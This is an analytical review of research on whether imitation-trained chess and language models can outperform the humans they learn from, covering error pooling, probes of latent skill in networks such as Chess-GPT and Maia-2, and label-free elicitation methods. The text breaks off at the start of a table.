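Older research on chess errors gives some reason to doubt that weak players' blunders are as varied as the vote requires.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied endgames with at most six pieces on the board. Computers have solved all such positions, and tablebases list the outcome of each under perfect play, so the researchers could identify every blunder with certainty. They defined a blunder as a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Their data covered 24.6 million decisions from amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and 880,000 from international tournaments.

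They then tried to predict whether an amateur had blundered, using a sample in which half the moves were blunders. Features of the position gave 75 percent accuracy. The players' ratings gave 55 percent and the time left on the clock 53 percent, and neither improved the prediction once the features of the position were known. The share of legal moves that are blunders, which Anderson and colleagues call the blunder potential, gave 73 percent on its own. An increase of 0.2 in blunder potential affected the blunder rate more than a difference of 600 rating points. Skill did matter among players in exactly the same position, where ratings predicted blunders with 62 percent accuracy.

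Blunders therefore cluster in certain positions, but voting fails there only if players choose the same wrong move, and a position with high blunder potential has many wrong moves to choose from. Anderson and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the blunder rates well. Under this formula, an amateur is about 15 times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, and an elite player about 100 times. An amateur facing one sound move and 19 blunders would then go wrong 56 percent of the time. But the sound move would still receive 44 percent of the choices and each blunder only about 3 percent, so the sound move would easily win a vote.

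The formula in this calculation assumes that all blunders in a position are equally tempting, which is the point in dispute. It could fit well on average even if one wrong move attracts most players in a minority of positions.

Anderson and colleagues did find some positions that hint at this. In several of the most common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker players. The player to move had a forced win and could not lose, so players had no reason to gamble. Random slips should become rarer as players improve. An error that becomes more common with skill probably comes from something stronger players have learned, such as a rule that works in other endgames, and people who apply the same rule will tend to choose the same move. This is a conjecture, because the study examined whether players blundered, not which blunder they chose.

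In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and colleagues extended this kind of prediction to whole games. They counted a move as a blunder if it cut the player's winning chances by at least 10 percentage points. A network given only the board predicted blunders with 67.7 percent accuracy, again on a sample that was half blunders. Accuracy rose to 71.7 percent when the network was also given data such as the ratings, the clocks and an engine's evaluation. Another network predicted whether more than a tenth of players would blunder in a given position, with 76.9 percent accuracy on positions that occurred more than ten times. Those positions come mostly from the beginning and end of the game, and if only a tenth of players blunder, their moves would not win a vote.

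The Maia models are more informative because they predict the move itself. They matched players' moves between 46 and just over 52 percent of the time, depending on the model and the players' rating. They did better on good moves than on bad ones, which suggests that bad moves vary more. But the bad moves were far from random. According to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time even when someone makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away a queen.

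Maia plays the move it predicts, which is the one it assigns the highest probability. Whenever it predicts a blunder exactly, it would therefore make the same blunder. So pooling corrects fewer than three out of four of these mistakes, and some of the worst human errors remain. This does not mean that s is 25 percent, because positions where someone has just blundered are a small and unusually difficult sample.

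Lichess gives an example of an error that weak players share, which is playing the tempting but wrong pawn move b6 in a particular position. The nine Maia models predict that people stop playing it at a rating of around 1500. A model trained only on games by players below that level would make the same mistake at any temperature, and more reliably at a low one.

If weak players were noisier versions of strong players, a model of either group would choose the same top move. The Maia models for ratings of 1100 and 1900 agree in 65 percent of positions, while those for 1100 and 1300 agree in 79 percent. Some disagreement is expected, because a position may have several good moves and separately trained networks rarely agree completely. But the lower agreement between the 1100 and 1900 models suggests that pooling weak players' games does not fully reproduce the judgement of stronger players.

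Some evidence also suggests that weak players' moves vary more. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (Zhong, Huang and Greenberg, 2025) found that players rated up to 1000 were especially hard to predict after the opening, and suggested that novices often move almost at random. But players rated 2250 or more were also especially hard to predict at that stage, and the models used only the last four moves, not the position on the board, so this is weak evidence.

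Chess errors seem scattered enough for weak players to gain a lot from pooling, but not as scattered as the proofs require. No one has measured s for chess directly. To do so, someone would have to take positions that many players have faced and count how often the most popular move is a blunder.

### Shared mistakes in text

Popular misconceptions are the obvious candidates for shared errors in writing. TruthfulQA (Lin et al., 2022) is a well-known test of them. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) summarizes the TruthfulQA result as showing that models reproduce falsehoods common among humans. The voting account predicts this, because a wrong answer that most writers give is also the most probable continuation.

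It is hard to know how often each falsehood occurs in ordinary training text, so Krestnikov generated 5,000 maths problems and included each one twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the data, while in another all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. He trained small transformers on this data from scratch, then measured the correct solution's share of the combined probability of that solution and every wrong one his program could have generated. A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its data scores 50 percent.

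With random errors, the largest of these models, at 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution a probability of 59 percent. The smaller ones gave it less than 50 percent, partly because small models assign some probability to solutions that never occurred. With a consistent false rule, no model gave the correct solution more than 49 percent, partly because the solutions differed in length. The largest model therefore rated correct solutions slightly more likely than random errors, but not more likely than consistent errors. The one exception was a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in a problem, where the correct solution received 55.6 percent.

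Another of Krestnikov's experiments comes close to testing the worked example. Wrong solutions still made up half of the data, but he chose the false rule for each problem at random from a set of one, two, three, five or ten. With one false rule, the model preferred the correct solution to a single wrong one 47 percent of the time. This rose to 79 percent with two rules and 90 percent with ten. The correct solution's share of the total probability, however, did not rise.

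Krestnikov treats the jump as an artefact of the measure, because a model with no preference for truth would produce it too. Two equally common false rules split the wrong half of the probability, leaving 25 percent for each against 50 percent for the truth. He is right to discount this effect, since he wants to find out whether training itself favours truth. Low-temperature sampling, however, relies entirely on this split. The model does not have to prefer truth to falsehood in general, as long as no single falsehood has as much support as the truth. The experiment is limited evidence for this, since the model had only 3.5 million parameters and the test compared the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time.

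In larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, Krestnikov found predictable errors more harmful than unpredictable ones. When the model could learn to predict the wrong solution from the problem, the correct solution's share fell from 55 percent to 43 percent, though the model still gave it more probability than that wrong solution. Popular misconceptions are predictable in this sense, because the question tends to determine which wrong answer people give.

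For natural text, the available evidence is less direct and concerns whether different language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that two models both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choice among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

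More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. For the first leaderboard, the statistical model of Kim and colleagues implies agreement of about 52 percent when both models are one standard deviation below average accuracy, and about 74 percent when both are one standard deviation above. One would expect this if contributors get rid of their individual errors first and keep the shared ones, as the voting account suggests strong chess players do.

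In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. These figures are close to the worked example with s = 0.15 and contributors who are right 90 percent of the time, but these models were not equally good, and a vote can also do worse than its best member because weaker members outvote it. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. This doesn't show that the vote discarded knowledge the group had, because 15 people guessing independently on four-option questions would include a correct guess 98.7 percent of the time.

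All these figures measure the errors of models. The errors of the people who wrote the training text may be more varied, because models learn from overlapping collections of text and often have similar designs. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. Multiple-choice questions may also exaggerate agreement, because examiners can deliberately choose tempting wrong options. The results make it likely that shared errors are common in text, but they do not give a value of s for human writers, and that value surely differs between subjects.

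Zhang and colleagues also ran a test on language, but it does not resolve this either. Models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters answered questions about passages from Wikipedia, and their answers improved as the temperature fell. Popular misconceptions matter little when the model is given the relevant passage. The test also compared each model only with itself at other temperatures, not with the people whose writing it had learned from.

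### Following the people who know

Abreu and colleagues also looked for ways other than a plain vote to beat the best contributor. They tested them on an invented world of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, such as where a character died or who governs a place. Simulated experts each knew part of this world and wrote paragraphs of simple sentences about it. The researchers trained language models on these paragraphs and measured what share of the true facts each model could complete. Because every name was fictional, the models could not have learned the facts beforehand.

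The researchers began with denoising, the improvement that comes from differing errors cancelling. Each expert knew the same share of the facts and believed a random falsehood in place of each fact it didn't know. With 100 experts who each knew 20 percent of the facts, a model that always gave its most probable answer got more than 80 percent right. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as the individual experts. A model that learns from sentences can therefore act as a vote among its contributors, even when each one is usually wrong. The experiment is not evidence that real writers' errors are spread across different wrong answers, because the researchers drew each expert's errors independently.

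In skill selection, by contrast, the model follows the contributors who know each kind of input, because they write more of the text about it. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90 percent of legal questions and 10 percent of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 50 percent. If they write equally much about both subjects, a perfect predictor sampled at a temperature of 1 also scores 50 percent. If each writes 90 percent of the text in their own field, the predictor scores 82 percent at the same temperature.

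For two contributors a and b, Abreu and colleagues derive a condition that must hold for this to work. Let r_a(x) and r_b(x) be their average scores on input x, and let g(a | x) and g(b | x) be the shares of the text about x that each of them wrote. The model beats a only if the average of g(b | x) · (r_b(x) − r_a(x)) over the test inputs is positive, and beats b only if the same holds with the letters exchanged. Adding the two requirements gives

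E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

where E stands for the average over test inputs. In words, each contributor must tend to write more where they have the advantage. If both always write equally much, the expression is zero and the model cannot beat them both, in agreement with the earlier result about uniform averages.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If a is always right, b is always wrong, and a writes 90 percent of the text, the expression is positive. But the model is then right only 90 percent of the time, so it does worse than a.

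Selection can also correct an error that most people share. Suppose that 90 out of 100 people hold the same misconception and ten know the truth. If each person has one vote, the misconception wins. But if each of the ten writes ten times as much about the subject as each of the others, 53 percent of the text gives the correct answer, which makes that answer the most probable one.

To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the invented world into 5,000 areas and gave the experts different accuracy in each. A setting α controlled how closely experts kept to what they knew. An expert with accuracy c in an area wrote down a given fact from that area with probability α · c + (1 − α). In one version the experts knew 1 percent of all facts, and in another they knew 10 percent. In both, models came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and α was high.

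The test was fairly easy. α ranged only from 0.8 to 1, and even at 0.8 an expert who knows nothing about an area writes a given fact a fifth as often as one who knows everything about it. Abreu and colleagues present selection as the remedy for common misconceptions, but in the method they describe, each expert's false facts still come from random draws, and no falsehood was deliberately made common. Some of the success may therefore come from denoising. A harder test would give most of the non-experts the same false belief.

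Language may still have an advantage over chess, because people can avoid writing about what they do not know, whereas chess players must move even in positions they do not understand. The size of this advantage probably depends on the subject. Lawyers may write most of the text about contract law, but it is less clear that doctors write most of the text about diets.

### Combining what different people know

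Denoising and selection work only if at least one contributor knows the answer, whereas skill generalization concerns questions that no contributor could answer alone. Suppose one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. Neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, but a model that has learned from both might be able to.

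Abreu and colleagues tested this with experts who each knew one area and made no mistakes. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on paragraphs of single facts, along with 80,000 two-step facts. Both halves of each two-step fact were known to the same expert, so these examples taught the model the form of the question without revealing any answer that combined facts from different experts. On questions that required such a combination, the model was right 34 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for simple statistics about which entities and relations occur together. The model knew nearly all the single facts, so its difficulty was in combining them. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised the result to 37 percent, but rewording the two-step facts had no effect.

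Accuracy rose above 60 percent when the model wrote down the intermediate entity before answering. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization into selection, because each step then uses a fact that some expert knows. Written reasoning may therefore let a language model use pooled knowledge that it cannot combine in a single step.

They also offer a reason why a model might learn to combine facts. It could memorize every two-step fact separately, or store the single facts and learn a general method for linking them. If training favours the simpler solution, the model should learn the method once the number of two-step examples exceeds the number of single facts by some fixed amount. The invented world had about 54,500 single facts and the training data had 80,000 two-step examples, so linking should have been simpler unless that amount was large. Results improved steadily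 with more examples, but 34 percent is far below what a model that had fully learned the method would achieve.

Even the answers that the model combined correctly do not support the novelty claim, because two of the experts could have found them by talking to each other. Skill that no group of experts could supply would presumably require what Abreu and colleagues call "skill discovery", which they acknowledge their framework does not cover.

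## Do chess models hold skill that their moves do not show?

If pooling explains all of the ChessFormers' improvement, a model's output probabilities contain everything it has learned about good moves, and a low temperature only makes that easier to see. But a model could also compute that one move is better and still give most of the probability to another, because it predicts that the player will choose the worse move. The model would then play below its skill at any temperature.

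### Averaged errors and withheld skill

The two explanations predict the same moves in most positions, but they differ about what happens inside the network and about the positions its players get wrong.

| | If the model only averages out errors | If the model withholds better moves |
|---|---|---|
| Activations while it predicts a weak player | Contain what the player's choice depends on, but nothing that favours a better move | Also contain the better move, or the threat that makes it better |
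| Same position and weights, higher skill setting | No improvement, because there is only one averaged way of playing | Better moves |
| Positions where most players make the same error | It makes the error too, and more reliably at a low temperature | It makes the error, but researchers can recover the better move from its activations |

Better play at a higher skill setting doesn't show that the model also computes the better move at a lower setting, though. A model trained on players of every level could learn separate habits for weak and strong players and switch between them. It would still have latent skill. To show that a model computes the better move even when it predicts a worse one, researchers would have to find the better move inside the network during that prediction.

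Training does favor a model that tracks who is playing. Suppose that weak players blunder 60 percent of the time in some position and strong players 10 percent, and that each group supplies half the games. A model that cannot tell the groups apart does best by giving the blunder a probability of 35 percent. If the penalty counts only whether the player blunders, it averages 0.65 for this model and 0.50 for one that can tell the groups apart.

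### What Chess-GPT represents

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for such an estimate of skill inside two networks that he calls Chess-GPT. One has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million. He trained both from scratch solely to predict the next character in the records of 16 million Lichess games. The larger one makes legal moves 99.8 percent of the time. It cannot be replaying memorized games, because in a sample of 100 of its games, each had reached a sequence of moves not found in the training data by the tenth turn.

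Karvonen examined the networks with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a weighted sum of a network's activations (here 512 numbers per layer). Because a probe can compute so little, its success suggests that the network has already computed the fact. Karvonen trained one probe for each of the 64 squares to identify which piece, if any, was on it. On 10,000 new games, the probes classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly, compared with 74.7 percent for probes on an untrained network.

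Accuracy of 99.6 percent per square can still leave many boards with at least one error. If errors on different squares were independent, the whole board would be right 77 percent of the time. A reader raised this issue in the comments on Karvonen's earlier blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), pointing out that the accuracy reported then, 99.2 percent per square, is consistent with getting only half of all complete positions right.

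A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses its internal board, Karvonen picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece from the activations, without changing the game record. He then measured how often the network's next moves would be legal on a board without the piece. For the larger network, the share of legal moves rose from 40.5 to 92 percent, so the network uses this internal board to choose its moves.

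He used the same method to find an estimate of skill in the network. Another probe used activations from turns 25 to 35 to classify White as rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for a probe on an untrained network. The network was never given any ratings, so it had inferred the players' strength from their moves. The ChessFormers are the same size and take the same kind of game record as input, so they could presumably estimate skill too, although a rating cap leaves fewer differences in skill to detect.

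The board probes work best in layer 12 of the larger network, and the skill probe works best in the last layer. Karvonen suggests that the network computes the board and a range of possible moves while separately estimating the player's skill, and that this estimate influences the choice of move near the end of the network. Such a process would be withholding in the full sense. The order of the layers fits this suggestion but does not show that a stronger move is among the candidates.

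### Games that begin with 20 random moves

In a more direct test, Karvonen had the networks play Stockfish's weakest level, which he rates at about 1300, from positions reached by 20 random moves. The larger network's win rate, counting draws as half a win, fell from about 70 percent to 17 percent. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* (2024), a blog post on the same experiments, Karvonen suggests that this happened because players who begin with 20 random moves are probably bad at chess, so a good predictor should predict more bad moves. The drop could also mean that the network had learned only the surface patterns of normal games.

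Consistent with this, the skill probe classified 99.4 percent of 4,000 such games as played by weak players. This is weak evidence on its own, because the probe had only two possible outputs and had not been trained on positions like these.

Karvonen therefore changed the estimate. He took the average activations in 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average in 2,000 games by weak players, which gives a vector v that points from weak play towards strong play. During a game he replaced the activations x in several layers with

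x′ = x + αv

where α sets the size of the change and a negative α pushes towards weak play. Each win rate below comes from 5,000 games.

| Network and starting position | Unchanged | Pushed towards strong play | Pushed towards weak play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 50 million parameters, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
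| 25 million parameters, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The losses in the last column are weak evidence, since almost any disturbance could make a network play worse. The gains after random moves are much harder to explain unless the network could already play better than it did. Karvonen did not train it further, and one fixed vector cannot carry advice about particular positions. He reports the best settings he found, but there were too many games for chance to explain an increase of 26 points.

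A reader objected that random openings might make any game's result more even, whatever the players' strength. Karvonen tested this with two levels of Stockfish. The stronger one scored 81.2 percent both from the normal starting position and after 20 random moves, so this effect does not explain Chess-GPT's collapse.

The vector restored about half of the lost win rate. Karvonen says he cannot tell whether the rest is missing because the network plays poorly in positions so unlike its training data, or because the network has the skill and adding a vector is a crude way to draw it out. Both are probably true to some degree.

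Chess-GPT therefore has skill that its ordinary samples do not show, but the experiment gives no evidence of skill above that of the players in its training games. After random moves, even the improved network scored well below its normal level. Its best result was 72.3 percent, from the normal starting position. By the Elo formula, that puts it about 170 points above its opponent, or near 1470. The players in its training games have an average rating of 1690. Lichess ratings run higher than the scale used for Stockfish, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but Karvonen also thinks the network is weaker than the average player in its training data. The vector comes from the games of strong human players, so it points towards a kind of play that is already in the data.

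He also trained a network on 5 million games in which Stockfish played White at a rating of 3200, far above any human. According to his replies to readers, this network was only 100 to 200 points stronger than the one trained on human games. It played far below the engine level in Nardo's argument, although its training data was almost all engine games. A network's latent skill is limited by what it can learn from a record, however good the moves in that record are.

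### How a game record brought out ChatGPT's chess

Prompt formatting can also accidentally hide skill. People used to share videos of ChatGPT making absurd and illegal chess moves. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a prompt that made the version based on GPT-3.5 play at a rating of roughly 1000. The user told the model that it was a grandmaster and repeated the full record of the game so far in every later message.

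With this prompt, the model usually played legal moves for 20 to 30 turns, and it checkmated the weakest Stockfish level on Lichess on move 22. In ordinary conversation, it could no longer find a legal move by move 8 of one game and move 14 of another. The author guesses that the full record looks more like the game records in the training data, which are seldom broken up by chat. There were only a handful of games, and the prompt changed two things at once, so the results do not show how much the word "grandmaster" contributed.

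The post goes too far in claiming that one strange game proves the model fully understands the rules, since the same model later tried to move a rook through its own pawn. Describing the position directly did not help. When the model was given a standard notation that lists where every piece stands, which should be easier than reconstructing the board from the moves, it made its first illegal move on move 7. Its skill seems to have depended on a format that was common in its training data.

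The post now opens with a note that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct plays at 1800 to 2000, but this is a different model, so the prompt cannot account for the whole difference. A commenter playing White beat this stronger model in nine moves by marching the king up the board from the second move. The model copied each move until its own king was in the open, and was then checkmated. This seems similar to Chess-GPT's play after random moves, in that the opening resembled a game between players who weren't trying, and the model seems to have continued it as one. But this is only one game, and the model may simply lack the skill to play such a position.

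In all these cases, the hidden skill was well within the human range. The cases show that a model can do poorly because of the kind of text it infers it is continuing, which is a reason to distrust low estimates of its ability. They do not support the novelty claim.

### Asking for a stronger player

A user of Allie can request stronger play simply by stating a higher rating. The model has one learned vector for a rating of 500 and another for 3000. For a rating k, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues mix them:

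e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, with γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

A request for 1750 gives an equal mixture of the two. Maia-3, described in *Chessformer* (2026), uses the same method with end points of 0 and 5000. That paper is unrelated to the ChessFormers of Zhang and Zhu. Maia-3's developers trained it on blitz games from 2023 to 2025, resampled so that every skill level counted equally.

The arithmetic allows a request for a player better than any in the data. For Allie, a rating of 3500 makes γ equal to −0.2, which puts the result beyond the strong vector. For Maia-3, a rating of 4000 still lies between the two end points, although no human has played at that level. If the network had learned a general relation between rating and quality of play, it might extend that relation and play better than the players whose games it was trained on.

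There seems to be no published test of asking a chess model to play at a rating above its training range. Maia-2 does not allow it, because its highest category covers every rating from 2000 up. Even within its training range, Allie without search falls 240 points short of a requested 2500, so it is unlikely to reach 3500 on request. Karvonen's experiments also suggest a limit to scaling up the skill vector, as too large a multiple made Chess-GPT output illegal moves and random characters.

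*ChessGPT* (2023), which is separate from Karvonen's similarly named project, reports that stating different ratings in the prompt hardly changed the quality of a language model's moves. The model may have learned one average way of playing for everyone. Maia-2 uses the rating much more consistently. *Maia-2* reports that, as the rating rose, the model shifted steadily towards the correct move in 27 percent of randomly sampled positions, compared with 1 percent for the nine original Maia models.

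### What changes inside the network

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, used Maia-2 to test whether a model that imitates a weak player has less chess knowledge or uses less of it. They collected 1.15 million positions in which the model blunders at its lowest rating setting, plays the engine's best move at higher settings, and changes its move only once in between. In each of these positions, Maia-2 therefore predicts that the weakest players' most common move is a blunder.

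Researchers trained probes for 172 facts about the board, such as whether more pieces attack a given piece than defend it, or whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once. In nearly 94 percent of the positions, the weak player's move ignored at least one of these facts and the strong player's move dealt with it. The probes were right about 96 percent of the time at every rating setting. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93 percent accurate when tested at the lowest.

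So Maia-2 encodes the threat even when it predicts that the player will miss it. We would expect this from Yudkowsky's argument about human error, but it is unsurprising given the architecture. The first part of the network encodes the board without using the rating, which enters only in the later layers, so facts about the board would survive unless those layers removed them. Recognizing that a piece is under attack also takes much less skill than finding the best reply.

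Jiao and colleagues therefore also tested whether they could recover the move. They retrained only the network's final layer, which turns activations into move probabilities, to output the move that Maia-2 plays at its highest setting. For players rated below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. In the most informative version, they trained the layer only on activations at the highest setting and tested it on those at the lowest, where it still reached 80 percent. The activations for weak and strong players must be similar enough that the same simple formula can extract the better move from both.

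Retraining a layer can also teach a model new skill, and it takes further controls to distinguish this from revealing skill the model already had. Jiao and colleagues trained a different final layer for each of 71 facts and tested it on positions where that fact mattered. When the layer had been trained for a different fact from the one that mattered in the position, it did worse on average than the original layer at all but the lowest ratings. Getting 80 percent therefore requires someone to know in advance what kind of problem the position poses, which is a large part of playing chess well.

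The researchers also tried a method that leaves the trained weights unchanged and amplifies the internal features most closely associated with the relevant fact. This raised the share of best moves to 42.7 percent, while amplifying random features raised it to 16.3 percent. The 42.7 percent figure is probably a better guide to what the network could do with a hint.

Other results suggest that the rating changes more than the last step. The *Maia-2* paper found that the network's overall evaluation of the position does vary with the rating setting, unlike simpler facts about the board. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, examined Maia-3 at ratings from 700 to 2500. He switched off each of its 128 attention heads in turn (these are the components that carry information between squares) and measured how much the score of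 a particular move changed. He then calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered:

depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

For knight moves that attack the king and queen together, the average depth increased by 0.88 of the network's eight layers as the rating rose. One early head contributed about the same at every rating, while two later heads became four to eight times as influential and supplied 30 percent of the total effect at a rating of 2500. Litman concludes that at higher ratings the network uses specialized heads for work that it hardly relies on when it imitates beginners.

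If that is right, Maia detects the threat at every rating setting, but some of the computation for exploiting it affects the move only when the rating is high. Maia would then not simply be finding the strong move and suppressing it. The measurement is uncertain, because a head can do the same calculation at every rating while later parts of the network ignore the result at low ratings. Litman also found that blunders and quiet moves depend on deeper heads as the rating rises, so the shift is partly a general effect of the rating rather than a sign of better tactics.

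Both studies use networks that learned from players of all levels, and Jiao and colleagues exclude positions where Maia fails at its highest skill setting. Maia already shows the skill they recover when it is set to play as a stronger player.

### Does predicting a mistake require knowing the better move?

Zhang and colleagues were concerned that readers worried about superintelligence might cite the ChessFormers as evidence of a threat, so they wrote that they present no evidence of "novel abstract reasoning, but just denoising of errors". This is a fair account of their experiment, which measured moves and ratings, but it does not settle what the networks compute internally. Their only look inside the networks was a plot of the last layer's activations, in which positions with similar winning chances tended to lie together. That grouping does not show hidden skill, because weak players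 often know who is winning too.

A more specific version of Yudkowsky's argument about human error suggests that the networks should have more skill than the players they learn from. Whether someone makes a mistake depends on how hard the right move is to see, and the chance of seeing it rises with skill. To predict who will make a tempting mistake, a model has to recognize the right move too, because otherwise it will be wrong about everyone who avoids the mistake. Training should therefore teach the model to find the right move, even if most of those players miss it.

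*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) supports part of this. It added search to models that imitate people, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitated moves. In chess and Go, this improved both the models' play and their predictions of human moves, so looking ahead evidently helps to predict people. But search had worsened the predictions of the Maia models of McIlroy-Young and colleagues, presumably because unrestrained search favours good moves that people overlook. The improvement in the 2021 paper also counts against strong hidden skill in the imitation models. If those models had already computed everything about the better moves that helps to predict people, search would not have improved their predictions.

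The argument also depends on how many players find the right move. Suppose a position has 26 legal moves, one of them a tempting mistake, and 65 percent of players make the mistake, 30 percent find the right move, and 5 percent are spread evenly over the other 24. A model that cannot pick out the right move has to give it the same probability as each of those 24. Learning to recognize it lowers the average penalty by 0.82. If instead 95 percent make the mistake, 1 percent find the right move, and 4 percent are spread evenly over the rest, recognizing the right move lowers the penalty by only 0.009, less than a ninetieth as much. If players choose the right move only as often as each of the other unpopular moves, recognizing it does not lower the penalty.

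Training a model to predict the later moves puts some pressure on it to recognize mistakes, because an opponent may punish them and the record ends with the result. But the model doesn't need to work out the punishment until the mistake has been played, and mistakes that nobody in the data notices mostly go unpunished. Training therefore rewards knowledge of better moves when some contributors have it, but hardly rewards knowledge of moves that no contributor would find, which are the ones that superhuman skill consists of.

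A weaker form of the argument is still possible. A network might learn a general method, such as counting attackers and defenders, because it works in common positions. The same method could then give the right move in a rare position where every player in the data goes wrong. The chess results don't rule this out, but neither Karvonen nor Jiao and colleagues tested it, because their networks also learned from players who could have found the move. The ChessFormer trained on players rated up to 1000 would be a better subject, since any skill inside it well above that level could not have come from stronger players. Zhang and colleagues measured its moves but did not test whether its activations contain better ones.

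## What changes when no engine can score the answer?

Chess researchers can use Stockfish or the result of a game to tell good moves from bad ones. Most writing has no comparable test, and people disagree about what this means for latent skill in language models. Separating three uses of ground truth makes the disagreement easier to settle.

### Three jobs for ground truth

An observer can use ground truth to measure skill by checking how good an answer is. Ground truth can also help to train a model or elicit skill from it, by showing which changes improve its answers. It can also define what counts as better.

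In the chess imitation experiments, Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish only to measure play after training. The ChessFormers learned from moves and results alone, so they would have learned the same things if nobody had ever written a chess engine. Even the definition of better play came from the rules, which determine who has won, while Stockfish only estimates who will win.

Other chess experiments used ground truth for more than that. Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on Stockfish's estimates. Karvonen used games against Stockfish to select the best settings for his skill vector, and reported those. Jiao and colleagues used an engine to choose the positions for retraining Maia-2's last layer. The evidence for hidden skill in chess therefore depends more on a scorer than the evidence for pooling does.

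### Does a missing scorer hide skill or prevent it?

One side holds that the lack of a scorer hides latent skill but doesn't prevent it, which is right for a model that already exists. If the model's computation supports a better answer, it does so whether or not anyone can recognize that answer. Zhang and colleagues' definition of transcendence likewise includes a reward function that grades every answer and a learner that never receives the grades.

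A model may learn less in a field without a scorer. Chess players find out at the end of every game whether their moves worked, so even weak players have had some of their errors corrected by experience. In a field where mistakes have no visible consequences, a false belief can last for generations and spread to nearly everyone, and pooling people's judgments cannot remove an error that most of them share. A lack of ground truth could therefore lower the skill in the training data as well as hide it. If this conjecture is right, chess is a favourable case.

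The other side objects that without a scorer, nobody can test for the skill or draw it out, and that on some tasks people don't agree on what "better than every contributor" means.

*The Verification Tax* (2026) proves a version of the objection about testing for calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model would give the same answers with the same confidence in two possible worlds, but its confidence is fully justified in one and as wrong as possible in the other. A judge who sees only the questions and outputs has to give the same calibration score in both. On a scale from 0 to 1, that score is off by at least a half in one of them, however capable the judge. This is a worst case, though. A judge who knows the subject already has some ground truth, and logical relations between questions can rule out some possible worlds.

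The objection about elicitation is weaker, because a label-free method has already worked. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave a base model a set of claims and searched for the true-or-false labels that maximize

U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims) − I

The sum is high when the model can predict the label yᵢ of each claim xᵢ from all the other labels, which suggests that the labels follow a single idea. The term I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labelled true, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts from a few random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time. Wen and colleagues then trained the model on the labels it had produced.

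Wen and colleagues also tested a task that people do badly, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five annotators were right 60 percent of the time. The method reached 80 percent, matching training on the true labels, while prompting the model with the annotators' labels did worse. The model therefore had skill that the annotators' labels failed to bring out. However, outperforming five recruits doesn't show that the model outperforms the best contributor. Wen and colleagues could also confirm the result only because the bloggers had stated their gender, although the method didn't use that information to elicit the skill.

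The method did no better than guessing when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because that rule matched nothing in what the model had learned about good poems. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found a more worrying failure. They wanted political statements sorted by factual correctness, but most label-free methods sorted them by political leaning instead. No method they tried handled this kind of distraction reliably. Some methods also needed true labels to establish which end of their scale meant "true".

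These failures matter for superhuman skill because Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that may be more prominent in a model than truth. Representing what people believe helps a model predict text. If a label-free method finds "what people would call true", it will return the human answer even where the model might have a better one, and nobody will notice without a scorer. So people can sometimes draw out skill without ground truth, but they need ground truth to know that they have succeeded.

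Whether the objection about meaning holds depends on the task. A proof is valid or invalid even if nobody has checked it. But there may be no fact about which of two good poems is better, and if there isn't, a model cannot have a latent ability to write better poems than every poet.

### From proofs to poems

The table arranges language tasks from the easiest to score to the hardest.

| Task | What scores an answer | What would indicate skill above all contributors |
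|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs and code | A proof checker or a set of tests | Correct solutions to problems that defeated every contributor |
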